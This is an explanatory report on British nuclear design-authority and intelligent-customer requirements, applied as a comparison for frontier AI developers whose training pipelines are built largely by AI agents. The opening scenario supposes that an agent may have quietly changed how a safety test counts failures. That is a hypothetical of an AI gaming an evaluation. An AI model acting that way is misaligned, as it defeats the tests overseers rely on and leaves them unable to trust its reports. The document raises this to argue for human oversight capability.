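# Design authority and intelligent customer capability when AI systems do the development work

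## What are a design authority and an intelligent customer?

In British nuclear regulation, a design authority is the function within an organisation that has the responsibility and the knowledge to keep a hazardous design sound throughout its life. An intelligent customer is an organisation that can identify the work it needs from others, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects every company that runs such a site to have a design authority and to act as an intelligent customer, because the company is responsible for a plant that other firms mostly designed and built. A similar issue has come up for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as they hand more of their development work to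 AI systems.

Suppose an executive at one of these companies has to approve a new model for release. AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, alone or in teams) wrote most of the code that trained it. Agents also ran most of the experiments behind the choice of training method and built most of the tests the model has now passed. The engineers have read the agents' summaries and some of the code. The new model fails a safety test far less often than its predecessor did, which bothers the engineers because nobody on the staff can tell whether the model improved or an agent changed how the test counts failures. They could ask another agent, which might well answer correctly, but they would have no independent way to check its answer. What would the staff need to know before the executive could responsibly approve the release?

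### How a frontier model is made

Work on a model starts with pre-training. Engineers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values called weights, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. Post-training turns that predictor into something people can use. The model learns from examples of good answers. It also attempts tasks and receives a reward signal (a score from people, another model or an automatic check), which is used to adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In evaluation, staff test what the model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and how it behaves when it could do better on a task by cheating. In deployment, the company releases the model to users, monitors it and keeps changing the software around it. The stages overlap, and teams usually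 evaluate a model many times before they finish training it.

The training pipeline is all the data, code, reward signals, experiments and decisions that produce a model. It is the closest thing a model has to a set of engineering drawings, but the comparison is loose because nobody writes the weights by hand, and even a complete record of the pipeline would leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. AI agents can work on any part of the pipeline. For example, an agent asked to find out why a training run has slowed down will open files, run commands, read the output and choose its next step based on what it finds. It will then report back or change the code itself. If an agent makes a mistake in a reward check, training can carry that mistake into the weights, and engineers cannot identify it just by reading them.

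### Where the idea of a design authority comes from

The nuclear industry faced the loss of design knowledge as its plants aged. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the problem in the IAEA report *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003). The industry refers to this short report for senior managers by its series number, INSAG-19.

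The group started from how long reactors last. Owners typically plan to run a reactor for 40 years and may then extend that by decades, so several generations of staff work there. Hinkley Point B in Somerset ran from 1976 to 2022, according to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which DESNZ, the British energy department, submitted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that a plant is likely to outlast the careers of the people at the reactor vendor and other design firms, as well as those of its own staff.

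Meanwhile the plant keeps changing. Parts wear out, software and electronics go out of date, standards tighten, and owners want more output from the same plant. INSAG-19 observes that the designers hand over a great deal of documentation when a plant starts up but keep most of the highly specialised knowledge, and that over several decades some of those firms will change owners or disappear. The operator then continues to make decisions about modifications, operating procedures and spare parts without fully understanding how each one affects safety. Changes also interact. A power increase, a longer fuel cycle and a life extension may each look acceptable but still affect one another through systems that nobody examined together. INSAG-19 concludes that under these conditions unintended consequences become quite likely and the chance of an accident probably rises. It gives no accident statistics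 or case histories, so its argument depends on the mechanism it describes, which is plausible.

The remedy was a formally appointed body inside the operating organisation, which the group called the design authority, with access to all the underlying design knowledge and the power to approve or reject every change to the design. In aviation, the manufacturer holds the approval for an aircraft type and the responsibility that goes with it. The group gave several reasons for placing the design authority in the operator for nuclear power. Regulators hold the operator responsible for the design as well as for safe operation, and most countries' laws make the licensee alone liable for accident damage. Each plant is also often a one-off combination of reactor, conventional equipment and site, and the consortium that designed it often came together for that plant only. The operator is therefore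 often the only party that sees the whole design.

The group accepted that operators usually do not know every part of a plant in detail. It therefore allowed the design authority to assign parts to "responsible designers", outside firms with a formal duty to keep up their specialised knowledge. The design authority keeps overall responsibility and has to know enough about every aspect of the design to understand what those firms deliver. This knowledge includes why the design is as it is, which experiments and assumptions it rests on, and how to reproduce the calculations behind it. If the knowledge base is lost, the design authority has to restore it. All this can be called working knowledge, meaning what an organisation needs to know to explain a design, change it safely and rebuild it.

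The IAEA has since included this advice in its safety standards. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* quotes the agency's design standard, SSR-2/1, which requires every operating organisation to have a formally designated entity responsible for the safety of the plant design.

A frontier developer does not have the 40-year problem, because its models stay in use for a few years at most and the people who directed the work are usually still at the company. In the release case above, the gap opens much sooner because no member of staff ever had the missing knowledge. INSAG-19 assumes that somebody once understood each part of the design and that the task is to keep that understanding. For code or experiments that agents produced and nobody studied, a developer would first have to acquire it.

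### The terms at one plant

The remaining terms are easier to follow with one power station as an example. Torness, in Scotland, has two gas-cooled reactors dating from 1988. Each has eight gas circulators, machines that drive coolant gas through the core. When the operators shut one reactor down for planned refuelling in November 2023, four of its circulators at first failed to run on their variable speed drives. The other four kept the reactor cool. DESNZ records that the company had not acted promptly on the lessons of a similar event earlier that year. Suppose the company now wants to fit a new type of drive.

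The duty holder is the organisation or post-holder that the law or a regulator holds responsible for the safety of an activity. ONR uses the term broadly, to cover suppliers and reactor vendors within its remit as well as site operators. At Torness the most important duty holder is EDF Energy Nuclear Generation Ltd, the licensee, which means it holds the nuclear site licence. If an outside firm makes the new drives badly, the licensee is still responsible for the safety of the reactor.

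A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity or system is safe enough in its stated use. The one for Torness has to cover, among other things, how the reactor stays cool after a shutdown. Losing four drives left the plant within its safety case but removed part of the reserve it was supposed to have. New drives that fail in different ways could undermine the argument even if they worked perfectly on the test bench.

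That is why the proposal goes to the design authority. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) places this function inside the licensee and describes it as the collective capability of several post-holders, so a single chief engineer would not be enough. The department can have any name, as long as an inspector can identify the function. At Torness, the design authority's engineers would have to work out how the new drives affect the claims in the safety case, and they could reject the proposal.

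The design authority's staff might not know the inner workings of a circulator. The licensee could then appoint the original manufacturer, or a successor, as responsible designer, formally responsible for maintaining that detailed knowledge. ONR describes the design authority as then becoming the intelligent customer for what the responsible designer delivers.

Definitions of the intelligent customer vary slightly, but the differences matter. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) quotes an IAEA definition that covers specifying a product or service and later assessing whether it meets the specification. ONR's own definition also includes understanding where and when work is needed, and supervising and controlling the work while it is going on. A buyer of drives who wrote a good specification and ran a good acceptance test would satisfy the IAEA definition.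 ONR would also want the licensee to have noticed that the drives needed replacing, and to have watched how the supplier did the work. ONR's broader definition is much more demanding when a final test may miss a product's faults, which is the worry in the release case.

A licensee's core safety capability is the knowledge, experience and staff it must keep in its own organisation to stay in control of safety. At Torness it would include engineers who can read and challenge the manufacturer's fault analysis. Not all of these people need to be employees. ONR accepts "embedded contractors", people from outside firms who go through the licensee's own training and competence checks and work to its arrangements under the same supervision as staff.

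The nuclear baseline is the licensee's record of the posts, numbers and competences it needs for safety. It is wider than the core safety capability because it includes every post or role that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear safety, from those in the control room to the person who drafts safety documents. For the circulators, it might list two posts for electrical engineers competent on the drives, with an allowance for leave and sickness. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) sets the test as whether the people in post can realistically do the work to the required standard in the time they have, not just whether the posts are filled.

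Each of those engineers must also be a suitably qualified and experienced person (SQEP), which means the licensee has assessed and recorded their competence for a particular safety role. The status applies only to that role, so an engineer who is SQEP to approve changes to the drives may not be SQEP to approve a change to the fuel.

### What is law and what is guidance

British nuclear regulation is goal-setting. The regulator, ONR, states the outcome, and the duty holder works out how to reach it, including details such as which drive to buy, and shows that it has done so. ONR contrasts this with prescriptive systems abroad, where a new technology may need new rules before anyone can use it, and argues that the British approach leaves ownership of safety with the industry. The duty holder therefore needs people who understand its solution well enough to argue that it is safe, which demands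 much more understanding than following a detailed rulebook.

The binding requirements begin with the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence. Only a corporate body can hold a licence, and ONR attaches conditions to it. There are 36 standard conditions, and DESNZ notes that breaking one is an offence. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces their wording. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning. Condition 12 requires it to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced persons perform duties that may affect safety.

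Condition 36, on organisational capability, matters most here. ONR's inspection guide *LC 36* (current issue April 2026) sets out the text, which requires the licensee to provide and maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. The licensee must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its safety significance, and document why it is safe. ONR can order the licensee to halt a reorganisation, and the licensee may not resume it without ONR's consent. Inspectors also look out for "salami slicing", where a company splits one large change into small ones that each seem too minor to examine. A licensee that moved its engineers' work to AI systems one task at a time would be an obvious candidate for this scrutiny.

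Many British safety duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets a duty holder weigh the cost and trouble of a measure against the risk it removes. ONR points out that this applies only to duties that use those words. The sentence in condition 36 that requires "adequate" resources does not use them. A licensee short of competent people would therefore seem to gain little from arguing that more would cost too much, and would have to show that the people it has are enough.

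The terms "design authority" and "intelligent customer" come from ONR's technical assessment guides, not from condition 36. ONR describes the guides as non-prescriptive guidance, written mainly for its inspectors and published so that duty holders can see what to expect. A licensee does not break the law merely by having no department called a design authority. But the guides record what ONR regards as good practice, and an inspector who finds that nobody in the company can explain its design has grounds to ask whether the company is meeting conditions 12 and 36. Although a prosecution would have to be based on a condition or the statute, licensees have strong practical reasons to treat the guides as more than advice.

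These nuclear rules do not bind frontier developers as such. The licence conditions apply to nuclear sites, and the separate defence regime covers submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, for which the design authority is outside the licensee. A developer that sold software to a nuclear power station might come within ONR's remit as a supplier, but only in relation to the station's safety, not how the developer trains its models. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives employers in every industry a general duty towards staff and others affected by their work, but it does not impose a site licence or its 36 conditions. AI developers can use the nuclear requirements only as a standard of comparison. The requirements are a detailed and long-used account of what a company should know about a hazardous thing that it did not build by hand.

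## What must a nuclear licensee keep in its own organisation?

A nuclear licensee can buy in most of the work of designing, analysing and building its plant, but ONR expects it to keep enough knowledge to judge that work and enough authority to refuse it. ONR does not fix a number of engineers or list the tasks that must stay in-house. Its guides on design authority and on intelligent customers each set out seven principles, with questions for inspectors to ask under each. The guides overlap because both functions belong to the licensee's core safety capability.

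### The design authority's place in the company

ONR wants the design authority to be independent of operations, the part of the company that runs the plant, to avoid a conflict of interest. Operations managers are responsible for producing electricity, and an engineer who reports to one of them may find it hard to argue that the plant should stay shut until someone has redone a calculation. The head of the design authority therefore needs to report to the licensee's board, directly or through an executive director, so that the board hears an authoritative view of the design. The licensee can run the design authority as one department or spread it across several. If there are several, an "authorised designer" who knows the relevant part of the plant must head each one, and one person must still oversee the whole function.

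The World Nuclear Association's 2017 advice on setting up a design authority separates it less strictly from plant operations. It recommends that the design authority report to senior management, such as a vice president at the plant, and include representatives of the operating staff. The advice is based largely on American experience. A design authority like this would probably know more about how the plant behaves from day to day, but an ONR inspector might well question its independence.

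The design authority also needs the final say on proposed design changes. It does not have to study every change in the same depth, as long as the licensee has a process for deciding how closely to involve it. ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) describes such a process at the company behind Sizewell C, a twin-reactor power station in Suffolk that was then awaiting a licence. The company sorts design changes into four categories. The design authority must formally accept any change in category 1 or 2 before the engineering and delivery director can carry it out, and the company also seeks advice from its nuclear safety committee on category 1 changes. For categories 3 and 4, the design authority checks a sample afterwards.

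This authority extends to "concessions", permissions to use an item that departs from its specification. For example, a supplier might deliver a valve with a casing slightly thinner than the drawing requires. The supplier may believe the difference is harmless, and may be right, but it probably does not know which claims in the safety case depend on the thickness. ONR expects suppliers at every level to report such departures so that the design authority can assess them. The licensee may let a main contractor handle concessions that do not affect the technical specification, but the design authority must still be told about all of them and be able to overrule the contractor. It must also keep track of the total, because a plant could accumulate many small departures that nobody had considered together.

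The design authority has less power over a running plant. It must have formal authority to recommend that operations change or stop, but ONR does not require it to be able to order a shutdown. The licensee must document how the design authority and the operations function will settle disagreements. ONR also thinks the operations function should normally own the safety case for an existing plant, because the people who run the plant are directly responsible for its safety. The design authority maintains the design part of the case by recording modifications and approving the justification for each one. It may own the whole safety case during construction of a new plant that has no operators yet.

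The design authority needs to understand the plant to use these powers well. ONR asks for the capability to understand the "totality" of the design and the safety case at each stage of the plant's life. Before the plant enters a new stage, such as commissioning after construction, the design authority must show that it will have the capability to support that stage. The knowledge has to exist both in records that people can find and in the expertise of staff, and ONR wants licensees to capture what key individuals know informally before they leave. The design authority also has to review the plant regularly, even when no one has proposed a change, looking at matters such as reliability and single causes that could disable several components at once. For this it needs full and immediate access to information from the rest of the company and from outside designers.

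### What a licensee can hand to a responsible designer

When a design authority assigns part of the design to a responsible designer, ONR expects a contract that obliges the outside firm to maintain its specialised knowledge and competence in detailed design. The contract should let the design authority, and ONR where appropriate, inspect whether the firm is doing so. The licensee also needs a plan to keep access to the knowledge if the firm becomes insolvent or another company buys it. Inspectors check that the firm cannot bypass the design authority by settling technical matters directly with the plant's maintenance engineers, which easily becomes a habit when the two groups have worked together for years.

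ONR follows the IAEA's advisory group in allowing the design authority to assign tasks but not its overall responsibility for the design. The design authority therefore needs broad knowledge, but this can be fairly shallow in places where a named outside firm holds the detail. ONR expects even the ability to reproduce design calculations to come normally from a close contract with the responsible designer. If that designer did not originally design the plant, the design authority has to take special care to verify the designer's competence.

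In its guide on intelligent customers, ONR says that a responsible designer may have a role for the whole life of the plant, but that the licensee must always treat it as an external resource and never as part of its core safety capability. The licensee can count embedded contractors towards that capability but not the firm that designed the reactor, even though that firm's staff may understand the reactor better than anyone else. If nobody at the licensee can explain why a cooling system has three pumps, the licensee cannot satisfy an inspector by saying that the designer knows.

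### The five abilities of an intelligent customer

ONR's definition of an intelligent customer contains five abilities. Suppose a licensee hires a specialist firm to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a large coolant pipe broke. The licensee would need to be able to:

1. Understand where and when work is needed. Its engineers have to notice that the safety case needs a new calculation, perhaps because the company is about to load a different type of fuel.
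2. Specify the work, including which sizes of break and which operating states the calculation must cover.
3. Understand and set suitable standards, such as how the firm must validate its computer code and how much margin the result must leave.
4. Supervise and control the work while the firm is doing it, when a wrong assumption is still cheap to correct.
5. Review, evaluate and accept the result, which means deciding whether it supports the claim in the safety case before anyone relies on it.

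ONR gives the example of a licensee that pays contractors to prepare a safety case. The licensee must make sure that the contractors are competent, follow an appropriate method, and use the correct data and assumptions. It must also know enough to understand the limits of the analysis, to question and challenge it, and to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. But ONR says that the licensee "need not necessarily" have the depth of knowledge to do the detailed analysis itself.

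For the broken pipe, the licensee's engineer would have to know, for instance, that the firm had validated the code that models the escaping coolant only for pipes up to a certain size, that the peak temperature depended heavily on how quickly the emergency pumps started, and which parts of the safety case would fail if the pumps were slower than assumed. The engineer would not have to write the code or even know how to run it. Having to lead the presentation makes this knowledge hard to fake, because someone who has read only the executive summary will struggle when an inspector asks what would change the conclusion.

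Without this concession, a licensee could hardly buy specialist work. But people who have never done a certain kind of analysis may not know which questions to ask about it. ONR does not define how much knowledge is enough. It expects the licensee to make an informed judgement about the depth it needs for each function, and the inspector then assesses that judgement. Under the same concession, staff at the frontier developer in the release case would not need to be able to write the training code that the agents wrote, but they would need to know what could make a count of failures fall without any improvement in the model, and to be able to check whether that had happened.

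### Deciding what to buy

Before it hires anyone, a licensee should have a "make or buy" policy, ONR's term for a written rationale for which work it keeps and which it contracts out. The policy must consider both short-term and long-term effects on safety. Cost may influence the choice but may not override safety. ONR recognises that an established licensee's use of contractors may have grown without a coherent policy, and asks such a licensee to justify its current arrangements. Inspectors examine some kinds of contract more closely than others, and may question whether a licensee can remain in control if it proposes to contract out the management of an activity. The licensee must be what ONR calls the "controlling mind", able to make its own decisions on safety and act on them.

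The policy works alongside a vulnerability assessment, in which the licensee considers what would happen if it lost a contractor or a key member of staff. A dependency is more serious when few firms offer the service, many customers want it, the job requires knowledge of that particular site, or no competent replacement is available in-house or on the market. ONR is especially concerned about "singletons", where only one person or firm can do an essential job. A licensee may accept such a dependency, but it has to justify the decision, explain who would take over if the contract ended, and track the actions it has taken to reduce the risk. ONR expects licensees to review the assessment regularly, because a service that several firms offer today may have only one supplier in ten years.

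The board of directors is the ultimate intelligent customer for all work done on the company's behalf at the site. It should own the make-or-buy policy, monitor how well contractors perform, and make sure someone has challenged any plan to shrink the core safety capability. ONR also regards it as good practice to train board members for this role. The directors cannot review pipe-break calculations themselves, but they can find out whether the company still employs people who can, and refuse a reorganisation that would remove those people.

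How closely a licensee must supervise work depends on the hazard and the contractor. A licensee can supervise a firm less closely if it has examined the firm's quality arrangements and seen it perform well, but the licensee's legal accountability stays the same. The duty applies throughout the supply chain. Contractors' staff must be as well qualified for a role as the licensee's own staff would be, including those who make components or write documents far from the site. ONR also advises licensees to avoid unnecessarily long chains of subcontractors, in which requirements can get lost.

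### What counts as proof

An inspector tests this by choosing some contracts and asking the licensee to account for them. According to ONR's list of points to check, the licensee should be able to explain how it knew that it needed outside expertise, how the work related to the safety case, and how it derived the specification. It should also explain how it assessed the technical quality of the bids, why it thought the winning contractor suited the task, and how it monitored the work and decided that the result was good enough. The inspector will also check whether the nuclear baseline identifies the posts with intelligent customer roles and whether the people in those posts are demonstrably competent. On a construction project, there should be a record of each formal handover of these roles.

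Much of this proof consists of people explaining their decisions, and the Sizewell C assessment shows why inspectors want more than records. The company gave ONR's inspectors a training spreadsheet showing that 19 of the 35 posts with a more senior intelligent customer role had competent holders. After interviewing staff, the inspectors concluded that the data was "not credible". Yet when they interviewed key people to test their competence in safety work, they had no concerns about any of them. They suspected that this was because the teams were still small enough for their leaders to oversee everybody's work directly, and they judged the existing processes inadequate for the growth that would have to follow a licence. Finding good records but incompetent staff would be at least as worrying.

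### Taking over a design at Hinkley Point C

A company building a new nuclear power station has to acquire most of this capability during the project, because the vendor may own the design and usually understands it much better. ONR acknowledges that the responsible designer may hold much of the knowledge before construction. From the start, the licensee must be able to act as intelligent customer for that designer's work. It also needs a plan for what knowledge it will develop or bring in-house, and when. ONR expects the licensee's capability to grow and the designer's role to diminish as the project moves through construction and commissioning into operation.

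Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, is an example of this in practice. The licensee, NNB GenCo, belongs to the French energy group EDF and has held its site licence since 2012. EDF's engineering organisation in France is the responsible designer and develops the design and much of the safety case for the station's EPR reactors. ONR's *First Project Convergence Point at Hinkley Point C* (2014) records an inspector's judgement of NNB GenCo before major construction began.

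The inspector's view of the design authority was favourable overall. It combined very experienced nuclear engineers with younger, technically competent staff. It had just taken the project through an important milestone, the acceptance of a reference design as the basis for detailed work, and had overseen the designer satisfactorily in the process. Much of its knowledge came from secondments between NNB GenCo and the designer, and from engineers who knew both the designer's methods and the French reactor fleet. The inspector regarded this as a considerable strength. It probably was, since an engineer who has worked on a design can bring knowledge that was never written down. Such an engineer may also bring the designer's blind spots. A separate team of technical reviewers gave the company some protection against this. They examined the design authority's work and raised issues similar to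 those that ONR's own specialists had found.

The weaknesses were in particular disciplines. ONR's inspectors thought that the design authority did not have enough people to oversee the designer properly in four areas:

- control and instrumentation, meaning the systems that measure and control the reactor
- internal hazards, such as fires and floods that start inside the plant
- equipment qualification, which establishes that equipment will still work in accident conditions
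- human factors, the study of how people use the plant and make mistakes with it

The shortage mattered more in these areas because significant technical problems remained unsolved there. In some disciplines, the design authority's competence depended on one experienced person, who was either the only specialist or supported less experienced colleagues. The company had contingency plans for losing these people.

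NNB GenCo had chosen a "lean" model for its internal reviewers, with a small team that could sample only some of the designer's work. ONR accepted this on the understanding that the design authority would oversee the rest, and said it needed more confidence in the design authority's performance and staffing. The company was also building up a team called Owner's Engineering to coordinate the designer's day-to-day work, so that the design authority could concentrate on safety. Recruitment for that team was behind plan. If it stayed behind, the design authority would have to keep coordinating the designer as well as judging the designer's work, and the inspector warned that this could threaten its ability to act as an intelligent customer. The group had also delayed its decision to fund construction, and in 2013 NNB GenCo cut its organisation significantly while trying to keep its expertise.

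In another report on the project from the same year, ONR asked the company to keep the designer under "active surveillance" so that the company would get an adequate safety case. A buyer that reviewed only the finished safety case might not find a serious problem until after the concrete was poured.

More recent inspections cover narrower questions. By July 2025, Nuclear Services, which carries out work for the licensee, had become a separate legal entity. Inspectors checked whether the licensee could keep control of that work, and ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) records a green rating for organisational capability, the best on a scale of green, amber and red. After a two-day inspection that June, ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records the same rating for the company's arrangements for identifying, tracking and implementing design changes during installation and commissioning. These ratings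 are good evidence that the company controls its contractors and its design changes, but they do not directly show whether the four thinly staffed disciplines now have enough people.

### Copying a design and its paperwork

Sizewell C is meant to be a near copy of Hinkley Point C, with the same reactor design apart from site-specific features, largely the same suppliers, and a design authority organised in the same way. This ought to make it easier for the second company to learn from the first, including from its mistakes, but ONR's inspectors found that it also created a temptation to accept earlier work without examining it. When they asked how the company assured itself that documents from Hinkley Point C were a sound basis for its own contracts, they got contradictory answers. Staff said that a review process triggered a check on the information, but also that the company was neither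 rechecking the document packs nor sampling a few of them. The inspectors advised the company to make clear how it assured the quality of what it inherited. They also pointed out that copying a design conflicts with learning from experience, which usually means changing something.

An affiliated company supplied technical support to both projects and did some of its work for Sizewell C without the required oversight. ONR raised this as a formal issue, which the Sizewell C company resolved by adding the affiliate's staff to its nuclear baseline.

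Despite these problems, the inspectors judged that both the design authority and the intelligent customer arrangements were good enough for a licence at that stage, with no significant construction planned for some time. They still recommended, on grounds of organisational capability, that ONR not grant one. The shareholders' agreement failed the "controlling mind" requirement because it gave control of key safety and security policies to a holding company instead of the applicant. However good the applicant's engineers were, the holding company could have changed the policies they worked under. ONR also had an outstanding concern about ownership of the land. ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* records that the applicant, by then under a new name, was ready for a licence, and ONR (2024) announced in May of that year that it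 had granted one after the parties resolved both matters.

### Can a small or first-time operator know enough?

Both of these licensees could draw on EDF, which already designed and ran reactors. A company buying its first reactor from a foreign vendor would start with much less, and people in the industry have argued for years about how much it can reasonably learn. The main challenge to the design authority requirement has come from a World Nuclear Association working group that promotes standard reactor designs. *Design change management in regulation of nuclear fleets* (2012), a conference paper by the group's task force on design changes, calls the requirement "difficult to achieve" as nuclear power spreads to more countries and companies, including new and small operators. The requirement is even harder to meet for turnkey plants, which the vendor hands over ready to run, because the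 buyer has not learned the design by helping to develop it.

The task force went further in a study of aviation published in early 2013. It accepted that every operator needs a sound understanding of its plant, but argued that expecting each one to be the design authority "could be both impractical and expensive", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*.

The task force also made a safety argument. If each owner decides on changes independently, reactors that were identical at delivery gradually become different, and a lesson from one plant may not reach the others or may not fit them. Its example was the emergency venting system on the older type of boiling water reactor involved in the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Operators around the world had each improved the vents according to their own preferences. In aviation, the original designer always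 takes part in the response to a safety finding. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the aviation authority in the country of design may issue a directive based on the designer's solution after a serious event. Other national authorities then make their own operators apply it, so the whole fleet gets the same change.

The World Nuclear Association has since proposed an international, fleet-wide approach to design changes, in which operators of the same type of reactor would share experience and adopt similar solutions. Vendors would be more closely involved, and owners' groups, which bring a vendor together with the companies that run its reactors, would do more of the joint work. The task force wanted the vendor to have at least an advisory role in making sure that important improvements reach every reactor of a design. It also asked for more clarity about how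 much design knowledge an operator must hold, which seems a fair request because ONR says little about what "sufficient" means.

Some of these proposals would benefit vendors commercially by giving them a larger continuing role. People from Rolls-Royce, GE-Hitachi and Candu Energy, which all sell nuclear technology or services, helped write the 2012 paper. Its account of who holds the knowledge is still plausible, and it agrees with the IAEA advisory group's description of the problem. The comparison with aviation is weaker. The task force conceded that aviation's practices are difficult to transfer, because there are many more aircraft than reactors, nuclear operators have more time to react in a severe accident, and the law assigns accountability quite differently. The advisory group had already relied on that legal difference when it placed the design authority in the operator.

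ONR and the association disagree less than the word "impractical" suggests. Neither expects an operator to hold all the detailed knowledge, and both want responsible designers to keep much of it. But ONR wants a new licensee to learn steadily from the vendor and depend on it less over time, whereas the association wants the vendor to remain closely involved for as long as the plant runs. Hinkley Point C provides some evidence for both positions. Even with a large reactor group behind it, the licensee was still short of specialists in four disciplines two years after licensing, which suggests that a small newcomer would find it very hard to build this capability. But inspectors also found that the licensee's design authority could oversee the designer adequately in most areas, largely because it had borrowed people who knew the design.

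The regulator's latest guidance is *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations*, which ONR published in March 2026 as it prepared for applications to build research reactors and microreactors. It covers companies that will typically have fewer than 50 people on their nuclear baseline. ONR accepts that they will outsource more than large licensees do, including maintenance and plant modifications, but it expects them to have a strong intelligent customer capability. The licensee should be able to define all the specifications and judge whether the contractor's work is adequate. An applicant must also have a strategy for transferring the vendor's knowledge into its own organisation over an appropriate period. The UK government has promised more proportionate nuclear regulation, with any legislation to follow before the end of 2027 if parliamentary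 time allows.

When a licensee outsources more heavily, ONR warns that it may also have to examine the suppliers or parent company in more depth than it would for a large licensee, because they hold more of the capability. ONR will take account of a small company's commercial difficulties, but it does not accept the argument that a safety measure is not reasonably practicable because the company cannot afford it.

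ONR also concedes that small licensees can hardly avoid singletons or "double hatting", where one person holds two or more key roles. It asks for evidence that such a person is competent and has time for all the roles, and for careful contingency plans. Those plans may not help much at first. ONR acknowledges that when a long-serving member of staff leaves, the company can fill the post but often cannot immediately replace the experience.

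## How do defence regulators divide these duties between the Ministry and its contractors?

The Ministry of Defence keeps formal responsibility for the design of Britain's submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, while engineers in other organisations hold most of the detailed knowledge. ONR has little say over these designs. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 exempts reactors that form part of a means of transport, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 prevents ONR from imposing licence conditions that would affect the design of a nuclear weapon. ONR's *Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024) records that ONR has also agreed not to seek changes to either design. It gives inspectors a deliberately extreme example of the danger of such changes, in which extra cooling systems with pipes through the hull might make a submarine safer during maintenance, but each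 opening would make the crew more vulnerable in combat.

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), part of the Ministry, regulates these designs instead. The Ministry's policy is that, where the law exempts it, its own arrangements should produce results at least as good as the law would, so far as is reasonably practicable.

### Named posts instead of licensed companies

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) authorises individual posts, whereas ONR licenses companies. DNSR's *DSA02-DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) calls the accountable post-holder an authorisee. Each authorisee has a certificate listing the activities they answer for, such as running a naval base, and must comply with 36 authorisation conditions. DNSR has aligned these as far as possible with the 36 conditions of a civil licence.

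DNSR's Condition 36, on organisational capability, closely follows ONR's version. It covers the safety of activities as well as sites, so it can apply to a post-holder who runs no site. DNSR lists ONR's guides on design authority and intelligent customer capability among its sources of good practice. An authorisee may take another approach if the outcome is as good.

"Further authorisation conditions" deal with matters that do not arise at civil sites. Submarines and warheads move between organisations, so one of these conditions requires authorisees to cooperate with each other and with the designers. When a shipyard hands a reactor to the Royal Navy, for instance, the people taking charge of it need to know its operating limits and any past faults.

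The Head of the Nuclear Propulsion Project Team has design authority responsibilities for the reactors, and the Managing Director Warhead has them for the weapons. DNSR regulates both as formally as it regulates the people responsible for day-to-day safety, and adds clauses for them to several of the ordinary conditions. They must obtain DNSR's permission before they approve a reactor or weapon for another authorisee to use. DNSR can also direct them to withdraw an approval, and they may not restore it without DNSR's consent.

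Further condition 5 covers new designs. The post-holder must control the design process, document why the design is safe, and keep to a set of safety principles. Where appropriate, the post-holder must also divide the work into stages, and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) can forbid the start of a stage until it consents. According to the accompanying guidance, *DSA03–DNSR Defence Nuclear Safety Regulations of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the stages are meant to keep designers from overlooking a safety improvement early on and then rejecting it later because it has become too expensive.

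### Who holds the detailed knowledge

| | Submarine reactor | Nuclear warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable post | Head of the Nuclear Propulsion Project Team | Managing Director Warhead |
| Responsible designer | Rolls-Royce | AWE's Design Organisation |
| Does DNSR directly authorise a design role outside the Ministry's own post? | No | Yes, AWE's design authority role for Trident |

Rolls-Royce supplies the reactors under contract to the Ministry. It holds ONR licences for two sites in Derby, one for making reactor fuel and one for a test reactor, so ONR inspects it directly there. But it has no DNSR certificate for its role as responsible designer. DNSR normally checks the design work through the Ministry, although it reserves the right to approach suppliers itself. DNSR would therefore expect the Ministry to notice if Rolls-Royce's design work were poor.

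The arrangement for warheads is more complicated. AWE, formerly the Atomic Weapons Establishment, runs the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where Britain makes and assembles its warheads. It is an arm's-length body of the Ministry, so it is only loosely a contractor. Its Design Organisation acts as responsible designer, while a separate role within AWE, the Design Authority (Trident), shares in the formal approval of designs. ONR's *Letter of Understanding* (2026), a joint statement with DNSR, describes the Ministry as carrying out the approval and design authority functions "supported by AWE as the DA". AWE's own engineers can therefore check a warhead design before the Ministry decides on it, which gives the Ministry an informed opinion, but one from inside the organisation that produced the design.

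Some of the knowledge is in the United States. Britain receives nuclear information and components from the US under a 1958 agreement and the agreement through which it bought Polaris and later Trident missiles. DNSR requires authorisees to understand the limits and conditions that come with such items and include them in their safety analysis. DNSR may also examine the safety claims itself, even when an ally has already accepted the component.

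### What has changed since 2021

The division of responsibilities has changed little since DNSR wrote its guidance in 2021. The same two posts are accountable, although the one for warheads, then called Director Warhead, has a new title. The definition of a design authority has become looser. The 2021 guidance defines it as a function of an identified organisation in the Ministry, while the 2024 regulations allow it to belong to any identified organisation in the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the partnership that builds and runs the deterrent. That wording could include AWE or an industrial partner, but the 2026 letter still places the warhead functions with the Ministry.

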